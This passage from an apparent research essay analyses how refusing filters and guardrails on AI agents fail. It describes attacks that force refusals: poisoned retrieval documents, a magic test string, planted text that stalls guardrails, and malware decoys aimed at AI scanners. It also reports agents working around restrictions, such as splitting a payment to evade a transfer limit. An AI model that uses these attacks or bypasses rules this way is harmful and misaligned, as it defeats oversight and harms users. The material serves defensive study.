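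The clinicians placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs, and 342 triggered an alert. Strom and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the intervention group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group. This measure also counted an alert as successful if the clinician gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed.

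Four patients in the intervention group had to wait for drugs they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these delays. It had originally rejected the study because the new alert seemed so obviously better that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

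Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that introducing the alert "actually hurt people". Either way, the refusals left patients without treatment they needed. How long a patient can safely wait depends on the illness, just as the car's margin depends on its speed.

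Unlike the pilots at Warsaw, the clinicians could override the refusal. The delays still happened because an override only helps if someone realises it is needed and uses it in time.

### Comparing the two risks

A filter that checks a protective action can make two mistakes. It can refuse the action when it is needed, at a cost R, or allow it when it isn't, at a cost A. If p is the probability that the action is needed, refusing costs pR on average and allowing costs (1−p)A. The filter should therefore allow the action when

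p > A / (A + R)

Suppose an agent proposes to revoke a company password that a thief may be using. If the filter refuses, a person reviews the case half an hour later, by which time a real thief would have done $200,000 of damage. Revoking a password that nobody has stolen would cause a $10,000 outage. So the filter should allow the action if the chance of theft is above 4.8 percent. If a person could review the case within a minute, and the damage grew steadily, a thief would do only about $6,700 of damage, and the threshold would rise to 60 percent.

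Refusing when in doubt can be right if help arrives quickly and wrong if it doesn't, so a fixed threshold cannot be right in both cases. In the braking example, R is zero during the first half second and then rises sharply. The view that a false block leads only to a retry assumes that R is always small.

The drug trial gives a rough example of this comparison. If the intervention group had responded like the control group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111. The alert therefore stopped about 85 additional orders, but it also delayed four treatments. It did more good than harm if a delay was, on average, less than about 21 times as bad as one more patient getting both drugs.

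With only four delays, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 80. Some of the 85 orders may also have been justified, since certain patients, including some with HIV, need both drugs. A clinician who didn't reorder a drug within ten minutes may have ordered it later.

Most research on such alerts is more encouraging. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, finds that almost all reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured pat
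outcomes reported improvements there too. The exceptions it mentions include the four delays in Philadelphia and a study in which surgical infections rose after an alert was introduced to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment. But most of the alerts interrupted clinicians rather than refusing their orders, so these results are weaker evidence about filters that refuse.

For thrust reversers, A is so large that an interlock should refuse unless the aircraft is almost certainly on the ground. Suppose that opening a reverser in flight would kill 200 people, and that refusing to open one on the ground would kill only 0.1 people on average, because most runways are long enough to stop without it. The interlock should then allow the reversers to open only if the probability of being on the ground is above 99.95 percent.

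Better evidence can reduce both risks. Leyman notes that the Airbus A330 and A340 require only one main gear and the nose gear to be on the ground before the reversers unlock. At Warsaw, this condition would have been met three seconds after the first contact, a second before the pilots selected reverse thrust. The reversers would still stay locked in flight unless the sensors failed, because neither gear would be on the ground. Where no better evidence is available, the filter may need a recovery action, which a later section discusses.

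## Can an outsider make an honest filter refuse, and choose what the agent does next?

A filter decides from what it observes, so anyone who can falsify its observations can make it refuse actions it should allow. The attackers in the third section could disable events directly, but an outsider can sometimes get the same result by hiding a single sensor reading.

### Erasing a sensor reading

In *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018) model an attacker who can erase certain sensor readings before they reach a plant's supervisor. In one small example, the attacker erases the reading of a single event. Afterward, the plant is in state 5, but the supervisor has it recorded as being in state 4. The supervisor therefore enables only the events that belong to state 4, and the plant is stuck because none of them is possible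 in state 5.

Their longer example shows how this could happen on a road. Two cars, A and B, have to travel along a one-way road with four sections, and must never be in the same section at once. The supervisor controls some traffic lights and receives signals from some vehicle detectors:

| Entrance to | Traffic light | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | yes | yes |
| Section 2 | yes | no |
| Section 3 | no | yes |
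| Section 4 | yes | yes |
| Destination | no | yes |

Suppose A goes first. It gets green lights into sections 1 and 2, then drives into section 3, where the attacker erases the detector's signal. The supervisor's record still places A in section 1 or 2, so the supervisor keeps B waiting at the start. It also keeps the light at section 4 red, because the record shows that no car has got that far. A waits at that light forever, and B never sets off.

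The supervisor has correct rules and follows them exactly. The cars never collide, so the system passes Carvalho and colleagues' test for safety under this attack. They point out that a designer has to test for deadlock separately.

This deadlock would be easy to avoid. If the supervisor left the light at section 4 green whenever only one car was on the road, normal operation wouldn't change, and A could drive on after the attack. The supervisor gets stuck because it disables an event that is impossible in its model. When the sensors are honest, disabling that event has no effect, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the problem.

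False readings can also make a supervisor too permissive. If the attacker fakes a signal that B has entered section 4 while B is still in section 3, the supervisor lets A drive on, and the cars can collide. In another example, erasing a single event makes the supervisor enable an action that leads to an unsafe state.

Carvalho and colleagues study a defence that disables every controllable event once the supervisor detects an attack with certainty. On the road, that means turning all the lights red. This can prevent a collision if the supervisor detects the attack early enough, but if the attacker only wants to stop the traffic, the defence does that for them. Carvalho and colleagues leave the problem of blocking to future work.

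### What an attacker might want

An attacker who can trigger refusals might want to stop all of an agent's work, as in the road example. They might instead want to stop one protective action, such as an alarm, and leave everything else running so that nobody notices. Or they might want to route the agent, using a refusal to push it towards an alternative the attacker has chosen.

These aims require different amounts of control. To stop all work, the attacker only needs the filter to refuse often enough. Stopping a protective action requires a refusal at the right moment. Routing the agent to a chosen action also depends on what the agent does after the refusal, which neither the attacker nor the filter decides.

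Language-model systems are exposed to all three because their filters read text, and outsiders write much of the text that agents handle.

### False positives in guard models

Guard models are language models that classify requests as safe or unsafe. Most research on attacking them looks for harmful requests that they miss. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) describes an attack, first published in 2024, that causes the opposite error by making a guard model refuse harmless requests.

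The attack requires that a user's software wrap each request in a template before sending it, and that the attacker be able to add a short piece of text to this template. To find that text, a program starts with a request the guard model already refuses and repeatedly replaces or deletes parts of it, keeping versions that still cause refusals but are shorter and look less harmful. For Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, the search found text of about 30 characters that made the model refuse over 97 percent of requests.

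This version of the attack requires the guard model's weights, which are public for Llama Guard, and a way to change the user's template, for example through a software vulnerability or phishing. Someone with that much access could also break the software, but Zhang and colleagues argue that causing refusals is stealthier because they look like ordinary safety decisions to the user.

Poisoned training data can also make a model refuse. In one test, a ChatGPT model declined 78 percent of user requests after being fine-tuned on 20 poisoned examples. This attack requires access to the training process, so the attacker is hardly an outsider.

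Later attacks need much less access, because the attacker only has to publish something that the system will read.

### One document per question

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. If the collection includes a public wiki or forum, anyone can add to it.

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TabooRAG, an attack that adds one document for each question the attacker wants to suppress. The document presents the subject of a harmless question as risky or unlawful to discuss, and the model then declines to answer, even though the document contains no instructions. The model refuses without a separate filter, but the effect on the user is the same.

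The attacker never needs to query the target. It builds its own substitute retrieval system and has a language model draft a document. If the document doesn't rank near the top of the search results, or the substitute model still answers the question, the attacker's model revises the document using a record of what failed. It also keeps a library of approaches that worked on similar questions. Once a document passes both tests, the attacker adds it to the target's collection.

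Li and colleagues tested this on nine models with 200 questions from each of three datasets. The table compares TabooRAG with older attacks, using one of the datasets. Each figure is the share of questions the model stopped answering, out of those it could answer before the attack.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with an injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised nonsense text | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
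| Planted malicious instruction | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Fake warning telling the model to decline | 40.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

The older attacks are much less effective on the newer model, and a filter that screens new documents for planted instructions removes most of their remaining effect. TabooRAG works better on the newer model, and the filter hardly affects it because it plants no instructions. Across all models and datasets, its success rate with the filter averaged 62.1 percent and ranged from about 45 to 81 percent. The best older attack in each setting averaged 37.1 percent.

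Documents prepared against a small model also work on larger ones. Li and colleagues optimised documents against Llama-3-8B, and these stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3 percent of the questions. They suggest that developers train different models to refuse for similar reasons, so a text that makes one model refuse tends to make another refuse too. Most of the effect remained even when the model was also given every document containing the correct answer.

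Answers such as "I am unable to answer" count as successes, so some of the successes may reflect confusion about the evidence rather than caution about safety. The attacker also has to guess in advance what people will ask, so TabooRAG works well for suppressing particular topics but poorly for shutting down a whole service.

### A test string that ended conversations

For several months, a string of characters was a much simpler way to stop Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a response while the model is still writing it. To let developers test how their software handles this, Anthropic documented a string that always triggered such a refusal. According to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, it worked wherever it appeared in the text that the model received, including web pages, retrieved documents and tool output.

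One occurrence of the string could disable an application for a long time. Many applications send the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so every later request also contained the string, and the classifier kept refusing until someone cleared the history.

People soon used it on purpose. The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of his site, hoping to reduce spam from language models. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that was writing Wikipedia articles against the site's rules. An editor posted the string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding. Some days later, it replied to another editor on its talk page.

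The agent's own account, *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), is weak evidence but plausible on the technical details. Each time a scheduled session fetched the page, the session ended without an error message. The logs showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which made it look as if the agent had misbehaved. Its operator removed the Wikipedia task, but that didn't help because the string was already in the saved context. Finding the cause took twelve hours.

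Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026. Anthropic could do this because the behaviour had one known trigger, a string that software could also find and delete. TabooRAG has no fixed text to remove. Its documents work by resembling material that a cautious model has some reason to avoid.

### Keeping the guardrail busy

Many guardrails for agents are language models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. The agent has to wait for the analysis to finish, so an attacker can stop the agent without causing a wrong verdict.

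Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, place text in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a code repository. The text imitates the structure of a safety analysis, and the guardrail continues it as if it were part of its own task. A search program keeps the versions that produce the longest analyses. In tests on eight guardrail models, the attack made the analyses about 13 to 63 times as long. Six earlier methods, which mostly try to distract a model with puzzles or odd strings, made them at most 1.2 times as long on the one model used for the comparison.

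They then attacked complete agent systems. The largest increase in waiting time was 148-fold, in a system where several agents pass messages to each other, and a single check took over 12 minutes. When agents shared one guardrail, those with harmless work waited about two minutes behind the poisoned request. Text planted in a repository's README raised a coding agent's estimated checking time from 138 seconds to 59 minutes per task. The file stays in the repository, so it also affects the next person whose agent reads it.

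The obvious remedy is a time limit. The designer then has to decide whether the guardrail allows the action when time runs out (fail-open) or refuses it (fail-closed). Zhou and colleagues tried both with a web agent on ten shopping tasks, using a limit of 30 seconds per check.

With the fail-open guardrail, the agent finished six of the ten tasks, compared with five when there was no attack. But in one of those six, it entered payment details and placed an order while ten checks timed out in eleven steps. The guardrail was still running but had almost no effect. The fail-closed guardrail refused 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to draw much from the differences in completion. The timed-out checks are better evidence because they show what the attacker gains under each rule.

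A fixed rule therefore lets the attacker choose when the guardrail stops working, while the designer decides only whether actions are then allowed (fail-open) or blocked (fail-closed). Fail-open helps an attacker who wants to get a harmful action through, and fail-closed helps one who wants to stop the agent. An attacker who knows the rule, or can easily discover it, can pick whichever of these aims the rule helps.

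Setting the rule separately for each kind of action would help. Based on the harms described in the previous section, the guardrail should fail open where a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval, and closed where the reverse is true. The agent could read a page unchecked, for example, while a payment would wait for a person to review it. This limits the damage, but the shopping agent still can't buy anything during an attack. For an action like revoking a password that may be stolen, both errors do serious harm, so the attacker benefits under either rule.

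A longer time limit doesn't solve this either, because delaying an urgent action can do the same harm as refusing it. Filtering the input failed in their tests because a standard injection detector scored the planted text as almost certainly harmless.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable guardrail models are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. When they tried one text on several models, the wait grew 27.6-fold for GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9-fold for DeepSeek-R1, which is built for reasoning. Several of the models they tested were already old by 2026, so the figures may not apply to current guardrails. Designers of any guardrail that can run out of time still have to choose whether it fails open or closed.

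### Stopping one protective action

The clearest attempts to make a filter refuse a protective action come from malware that tries to stop an alarm from being raised.

Software teams often ask a language model to examine a package before they install it. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) analyses a malicious package from the Shai-Hulud campaign. The file began with text on a subject that safety filters are built to refuse, in order to make the scanner's own filter cut off the analysis. Earlier malware had instead tried to persuade scanners that it was harmless.

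Cohen gave the same file to several models. Claude refused in its chatbot, through its programming interface and in Claude Code. Gemini refused through its programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

The model could often do the job in the cases that were refused. Cohen describes responses that had begun to point out the suspicious code when the filter deleted them and replaced them with a refusal.

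Whether a refusal does any damage depends on how the scanning program handles it. If the program treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through. If it sends the file to a person or another tool, the attacker has drawn attention to the file. Cohen shows that real malware can trigger refusals, but doesn't report a victim whose scanner let malware through for this reason.

Other attackers have tried the same thing. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, from September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request that language models normally decline. ESET infers that the group expected the target to use an AI scanner, but doesn't report that the trick worked.

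An outsider's attempt to make an honest filter refuse probably often fails. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examines 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contain text aimed at AI analysts. The best techniques got the result the attacker wanted in about 35 percent of test runs. This figure covers every kind of planted text, including false claims that a file is harmless, so it isn't a success rate for refusals. Fetterman also notes that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders can always search for it.

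*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports results that look quite different from Cohen's. In all seven tests, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored planted text, including legal threats and references to weapons, and identified it as dead code or an attempted injection. But when readable code contained functions that worked like real malware, the model declined in all eight runs. The samples are small, and the tests used different texts and set-ups, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They do suggest that triggering a refusal in one set-up is weak evidence that the same method will work in another.

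The second result is a problem for defenders because real malware naturally contains functions that work like malware, so an attacker may not need a decoy. The AI platform Hugging Face had a similar problem after a break-in in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but the providers' guardrails refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Nobody is reported to have planned this. The refusals did little harm because the staff switched to a model they could run themselves and finished the analysis in hours, but a team without a substitute ready would have lost more time.

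An attacker may also want to stop a check on their own behaviour. Frichette points out that someone using a service with automated moderation could have put the test string in their own messages to make the moderating model refuse to process them.

All of these cases involve analysis and alarms, not a refusal to brake, roll back an update or revoke a password. The same method could in principle cause such refusals, particularly for software actions whose descriptions include text from outside. An attacker can't use text to influence a brake controller that reads only speed and distance, and would have to falsify the sensor readings instead, as in Carvalho and colleagues' road example.

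### Choosing what the agent does next

Someone who controls a filter can steer an agent by refusing every option except one. An outsider usually can't do this. They may be able to make the filter refuse one kind of action, but the agent then chooses freely among the rest.

The coding agent from the third section usually responds to a failing test by fixing the code. Suppose an outsider plants text that makes the filter refuse edits to the code, and the agent still asks the user, skips the test or deletes it in the original proportions of 7 to 2 to 1. It now deletes the test 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent, but 70 percent of the time it asks the user, who may notice that something is wrong.

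Routing therefore requires a refusal that the attacker can trigger, a predictable next choice, and a filter that allows that choice. Suppose the planted text triggers the refusal 60 percent of the time, the agent then makes the desired choice half the time, and the filter allows that choice 90 percent of the time. The attack works in 27 percent of attempts. If the attacker needs this sequence to succeed twice in a row, with the same chances each time, the attack works in 7 percent of attempts. If it must succeed ten times in a row, the attack works about twice in a million attempts. An outsider is therefore limited to short paths, while the filter's owner can guide an agent through ten steps with near certainty.

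Evidence suggests that outsiders can trigger refusals in a working agent. Zhou and colleagues found that their planted text made a coding agent's built-in risk check rate some ordinary actions as medium or high risk. Without the text, the check never gave a high rating. Under a rule that refuses risky actions, those ratings would stop legitimate work. The study measured only the ratings and the delay, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

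A filter that reads less outside text is harder to trigger in this way. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so planted text can reach it only by influencing what the agent writes in a tool call.

The agent's next choice may be easier to predict than it seems, because anyone can use the same commercial model as the target. An attacker can rehearse the situation many times and keep whichever version works best. TabooRAG already uses this approach to predict when a model will decline. The filter's owner can only select from what the agent proposes, but an attacker who writes the page or file the agent is reading can also influence the proposals, and can make one alternative especially convenient.

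In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that got Claude Code to run an attacker's code, in part by relying on the model to predictably decline something. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger tried three variants five times each, with success rates between 60 and 80 percent. The samples are small, and Rehberger calls them representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Even a much lower rate could be enough for an attacker who publishes a page and waits for many agents to visit.

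Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". Rehberger recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what they can reach.

This demonstrates routing through the model's own refusal, not a filter's; the filter only let the alternative through. The difference may not matter much for the agent's next step, since in both cases one option is gone and the task is still unfinished. But unlike an agent that declines an action because it has judged it wrong, an agent stopped by a filter may still consider the action right and look for another way to do it. Experiments are needed to find out how agents respond to a filter's refusal.

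## What do AI agents do after an action is refused?

After a refusal, an agent can give up, propose the same action again, supply whatever the filter said was missing, or look for another way to reach the same goal, which may be better or worse than the refused action. A filter's error rates don't predict what the agent will do next, because engineers usually measure them on a fixed list of actions, with no agent responding to the refusals.

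A guardrail's error rates on single decisions can wrongly suggest that it does more harm than good. *Influence Is Not Authority* tests AttriGuard, a guardrail that checks whether the agent would still propose a tool call if outside text had less influence on it. On single decisions in 24 constructed cases, AttriGuard refused 47 percent of authorized actions and only 36 percent of unauthorized ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In complete runs on other tasks, unauthorized outcomes fell from 17 of 70 without AttriGuard to 2 of 70 with it.

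### Two systems that only a refusal can tell apart

The first section mentioned Ray's proof that error rates and unfiltered runs can't predict a filter's effect. It uses two systems, A and B, in which an agent makes two proposals:

- In both systems, the first proposal is a violation with probability q.
- If the filter allows it, the next proposal is always acceptable.
- If the filter refuses it, the next proposal is still acceptable in A, but in B it is a violation with probability p.
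- The judge gives every proposal the same score, so it has the same error rates in both systems.

Ray asks how many acceptable proposals a filter must refuse, on average, to rule out every violation. In both systems it must refuse the first proposal, which is acceptable with probability 1−q. In A it can then allow the next one, so the average is 1−q. In B it must refuse the next one too, which raises the average to (1−q) + (1−p).

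Suppose q is 10 percent, p is 50 percent, and a filter refuses the first proposal and allows the next. Without the filter, 10 percent of runs contain a violation in either system. With it, the rate falls to zero in A and rises to 50 percent in B. More data from unfiltered runs would not help predict this, because the two systems differ only after a refusal.

In another of Ray's examples, which is closer to a working guardrail, a judge scores the agent's first proposal high 40 percent of the time and low otherwise. Eighty percent of high-scoring proposals are violations, as are 20 percent of low-scoring ones. Without a filter, 44 percent of runs therefore end in a violation, with 32 percentage points coming from high-scoring proposals and 12 from low-scoring ones.

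The filter refuses every high-scoring proposal, but it reduces violations only from 44 to 36 percent of runs because the agent tries again after a refusal. The new proposal always gets a low score, so the filter allows it, and 60 percent of the time it is a violation. These retries add 24 percentage points to the 12 from proposals that scored low the first time.

A filter that stores the earlier score can do better because it can also refuse the retry. Ray calculates that, to keep violations at 5 percent, a filter with a full memory must refuse 0.55 acceptable proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one that applies a fixed score threshold.

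### When to refuse if the agent will continue

Ray also derives a rule for when to refuse once later effects count. Let p now be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, λ the cost of a violation, and w the cost of refusing an acceptable action. The rule also needs the expected cost of everything that happens afterwards. Let Γ be this later cost after a refusal minus the later cost after allowing the action. The filter should refuse when

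λp − w(1−p) ≥ Γ

The left side is the immediate benefit of refusing, and Γ is how much refusing adds to later losses. If refusals don't affect the future, Γ is zero and the filter should refuse when p is at least w/(w+λ).

Suppose a violation is 20 times as bad as a false block (λ = 20, w = 1). With Γ = 0, the filter should refuse any proposal with at least a 4.8 percent chance of being a violation. That threshold rises to 19 percent if a refusal tends to provoke risky retries and Γ is 3, and falls to 2.4 percent if a refusal makes the agent more careful and Γ is −0.5. When Γ is greater than λ, the filter should allow even a certain violation, because the consequences of refusing would be worse.

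Designers usually know roughly how much harm a violation or a false block would do, but they cannot work out Γ from a list of labelled actions. Γ depends on the particular agent, its tools and the feedback it gets from the filter, so estimating it requires observing agents just after a refusal.

### Repeating, stopping and going around

Many agents retry a refused action. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails for tool-using agents, reports that the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 refused calls for 141 distinct actions when the guardrail gave no explanation, or about 1.9 attempts per action. With explanations, the model made 144 refused calls for 104 actions. Across all the models in the study, explanations reduced refused calls from 983 to 719.

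Explanations also helped agents recover, which means meeting the missing requirement, for example by asking the user for confirmation, and then making the call successfully. Recoveries rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent of refused actions, though some of the remaining actions should never have gone ahead. Overall task success rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be due to chance.

A wrong explanation can keep an agent stuck. *MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a refused call, or try others that the guardrail also refuses, until they run out of attempts. In one trace, a language-model judge kept refusing a flight search because the agent had not listed the details and obtained the user's explicit confirmation. The run reached 45 tool calls before the surrounding software told the agent to finish. The judge's input included the agent's earlier successful calls but not its refused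 ones, so it could not detect that it was repeating the same refusal.

Some guardrails change more than the proposed action. AgentWatcher, which *Influence Is Not Authority* also tests, cancels the pending call and deletes the tool results the agent has already read, so the agent continues from a different history. On 200 matched inputs, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks from 16 percent to zero, but task success fell from 60 to 28 percent.

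Ending the run after a refusal prevents the agent from taking any further action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it refuses the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This makes the model behave like Ray's system A for the rest of the task, but a single false alarm ends the whole task. Ending the run makes sense where an attempted escape is serious and losing a test run matters little.

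Other agents work around the refusal. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, it was mostly working around a restriction instead of stopping.

An agent may look for a way around a rule without first being refused. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave models a payment tool with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments. When asked to move $2,000, one agent made two transfers of $1,000. A filter that compared each transfer with the limit would have allowed both.

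Yu and colleagues ran each scenario once in an environment that blocked forbidden transfers and once in an environment that allowed them. In one group of scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer 82 percent of the time when the environment blocked them, but completed one only 41 percent of the time when the environment allowed them. This difference doesn't show how agents react to refusals, because the agents received the same observations in both environments. In the $2,000 example, the agent tried to send the full amount in the environment that blocked forbidden transfers and split the payment in the one that allowed them.

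### The same tasks with and without a guardrail

The most direct way to measure a guardrail's effect is to run the same tasks with and without it. Ray did this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter planted text meant to make them do something else. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before each tool call, a judge model rated the call's risk from 0 to 100, and the guardrail refused calls rated at or above a threshold. Ray tested a stricter guardrail, with a 3-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 50, and a lighter one, with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 70.

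The table gives the results for no guardrail, the lighter guardrail and the stricter guardrail, in that order. Each condition had 949 runs.

| Tasks | Runs per condition | Successful attacks | Task success | Calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 / 10 / 0 | 38.2% / 39.6% / 37.5% | 0% / 32% / 91% |
| Slack | 105 | 25 / 11 / 3 | 21.9% / 12.4% / 16.2% | 0% / 35% / 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 / 9 / 1 | 10.7% / 9.3% / 6.4% | 0% / 0% / 62% |
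| Workspace | 560 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26.4% / 26.4% / 16.3% | 0% / 3% / 85% |
| All | 949 | 45 / 30 / 4 | 25.4% / 24.3% / 18.0% | 0% / 12% / 78% |

The stricter guardrail prevented more than 90 percent of the successful attacks, but it refused 78 percent of all calls. The agent completed about 70 fewer tasks with it, and about 57 of the lost tasks were workspace tasks, where no attack had succeeded. The lighter guardrail's overall effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

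On the Slack tasks, the agent completed fewer tasks with the lighter guardrail, which refused 35 percent of calls, than with the stricter one, which refused 60 percent. This difference may be due to chance, since each condition had only 105 runs. It may also matter which calls a guardrail refuses, because one refusal at a necessary step can end a task.

In these runs, a judge's ability to rank risks was also a poor guide to how well its guardrail stopped attacks. In a separate test on instructions from the Slack tasks, the stricter guardrail's judge ranked an attacker's goal as riskier than a user's task only 44 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Gemma-2-9B did so 84 percent of the time. But attacks on the Slack tasks fell from 25 to 3 with the weaker judge, while with Gemma there were between 20 and 28, depending on the threshold. Much of the difference comes from how often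 the guardrails refused calls, since the one with Gemma refused at most 3 percent. The ranking test was also small, with only five attack goals.

### Attacks that appear only with the guardrail

When a guardrail prevents more attacks than it causes, the total falls, which can hide the attacks it caused. Ray therefore reran the 389 banking, Slack and travel tasks and compared the outcomes task by task.

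| Guardrail | Attack only without it | Attack only with it | Attack both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 | 9 |

Some attacks succeeded only when a guardrail was present. Ray takes this as proof that refusals changed what the agent did next, in a way that let the attack work. That is plausible, but the counts alone don't prove it, because an agent can behave differently when rerun with the same setup.

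There is good evidence that results varied from run to run. Without a guardrail, the attacks succeeded 45 times on these tasks in the original runs and 38 times in the rerun, so at least seven tasks must have ended differently. With the stricter guardrail, the number rose from 4 to 9. Ray ran all the models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make them produce the same output every time, and attributes the differences to the server that ran them. On the travel tasks, the lighter guardrail refused nothing in the original runs, yet successful attacks went from 8 to 9 in the rerun and completed tasks from 15 to 13.

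A rough calculation suggests that chance could account for all five attacks seen only with the stricter guardrail. If the lighter guardrail had no effect, its results amount to a plain rerun, and a rerun would produce between 22 and 29 successful attacks on tasks where the attack had previously failed. With the stricter guardrail, the total number of attacks fell from 38 to 9, about 24 percent of the original number. If it let through the same share of the new attacks and caused none itself, between five and seven would remain.

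Chance can't plausibly explain the stricter guardrail's overall benefit. If the guardrail had no effect, an attack that succeeded in only one of the two conditions would be equally likely to have succeeded in either. A split as uneven as 34 to 5 would then occur about twice in a million experiments. The lighter guardrail's split of 29 to 22 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that the guardrails reduce successful attacks overall is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they create new ones. The calculation doesn't rule out created attacks, since some of the lighter guardrail's 22 may well have followed from a refusal. Separating the two explanations would require running each task many times with and without the guardrail. If an attack succeeded in 5 of 20 runs with the guardrail and none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the guardrail created it.

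*LEANGUARD* shows how misleading single runs can be. Qwen3.8-27B's task success fell from 75.9 to 71.2 percent when refusals included explanations. The model solved 43 tasks only when refusals came without an explanation. But in the runs with explanations, it received no refusal on 35 of those tasks, so the explanations can't have caused those 35 failures.

### When the user's intended result survives

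Users want attacks prevented and their tasks finished, and the live study in *Influence Is Not Authority* tracks both outcomes. It used 14 tasks that required the agent to take a privileged action, such as sending money. The agent worked with no added text, with added text that agreed with the user, or with added text that conflicted with the user's instructions. Each combination of task and text condition ran five times with AttriGuard and five times without, for a total of 420 runs.

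| Added text | AttriGuard | Unauthorized outcome | Authorized outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | 0 of 70 | 41 of 70 |
| None | on | 0 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | off | 0 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | on | 0 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | off | 17 of 70 | 38 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | on | 2 of 70 | 47 of 70 |

The researchers had predicted that the guardrail would reduce authorized outcomes more when the text conflicted with the user than when it agreed. In earlier tests of single decisions, conflicting text had led AgentWatcher to flag every authorized action. In the live tests the opposite happened, with authorized outcomes falling by 11 percentage points when the text agreed and rising by 13 when it conflicted. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the 13-point rise alone was not.

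The runs with conflicting text suggest why the prediction failed. The agent reached the authorized outcome after 12 of the 13 unauthorized proposals that AttriGuard refused, but after none of the 9 authorized proposals it refused. If AttriGuard had let the unauthorized proposals through, the agent might have followed the planted instruction and never returned to the user's.

This asymmetry makes sense because when a guardrail blocks a wrong action, the right one is still available and the agent already has the user's instructions. If the guardrail blocks the right action instead, the agent has to get the guardrail to allow it or find an equivalent, and a guardrail that has misread the situation once will probably misread it again. Anthropic's engineers assume that a false block causes one retry, but in these nine runs it caused the loss of the whole result.

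The counts are small and not independent. Each task ran only five times in this condition, so the 13 refusals could come from as few as three tasks and the 9 from as few as two. The planted text was also a single fixed instruction, and an attacker who adapted it to the guardrail might succeed more often.

Ordinary measures of success can miss such losses. In 13 of the 420 runs, the agent passed the benchmark's own check even though the outcome the user had authorized was lost. In another 5, the agent failed the check even though the authorized outcome was preserved.

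### Looking for new harms

An experiment that measures only whether an attacker reaches one goal will miss any other harm that a refusal leads to. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) searched more widely, turning documented failures of coding agents into 15 conditional rules. Under one rule, the agent must not weaken a failing test unless the task calls for it, and must fix the code instead. They then ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

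These rules are instructions in the agent's context, and no separate filter blocks its actions. The agent itself decides to decline an action, so the results are only indirect evidence about what agents do after a refusal. The results are still useful because three reviewers examined every run for any abnormal behaviour, including unrelated file changes and false claims of success.

Abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 percent of runs, and fully successful results rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. The reviewers also judged what the rules changed in each of the 300 runs that used them.

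| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
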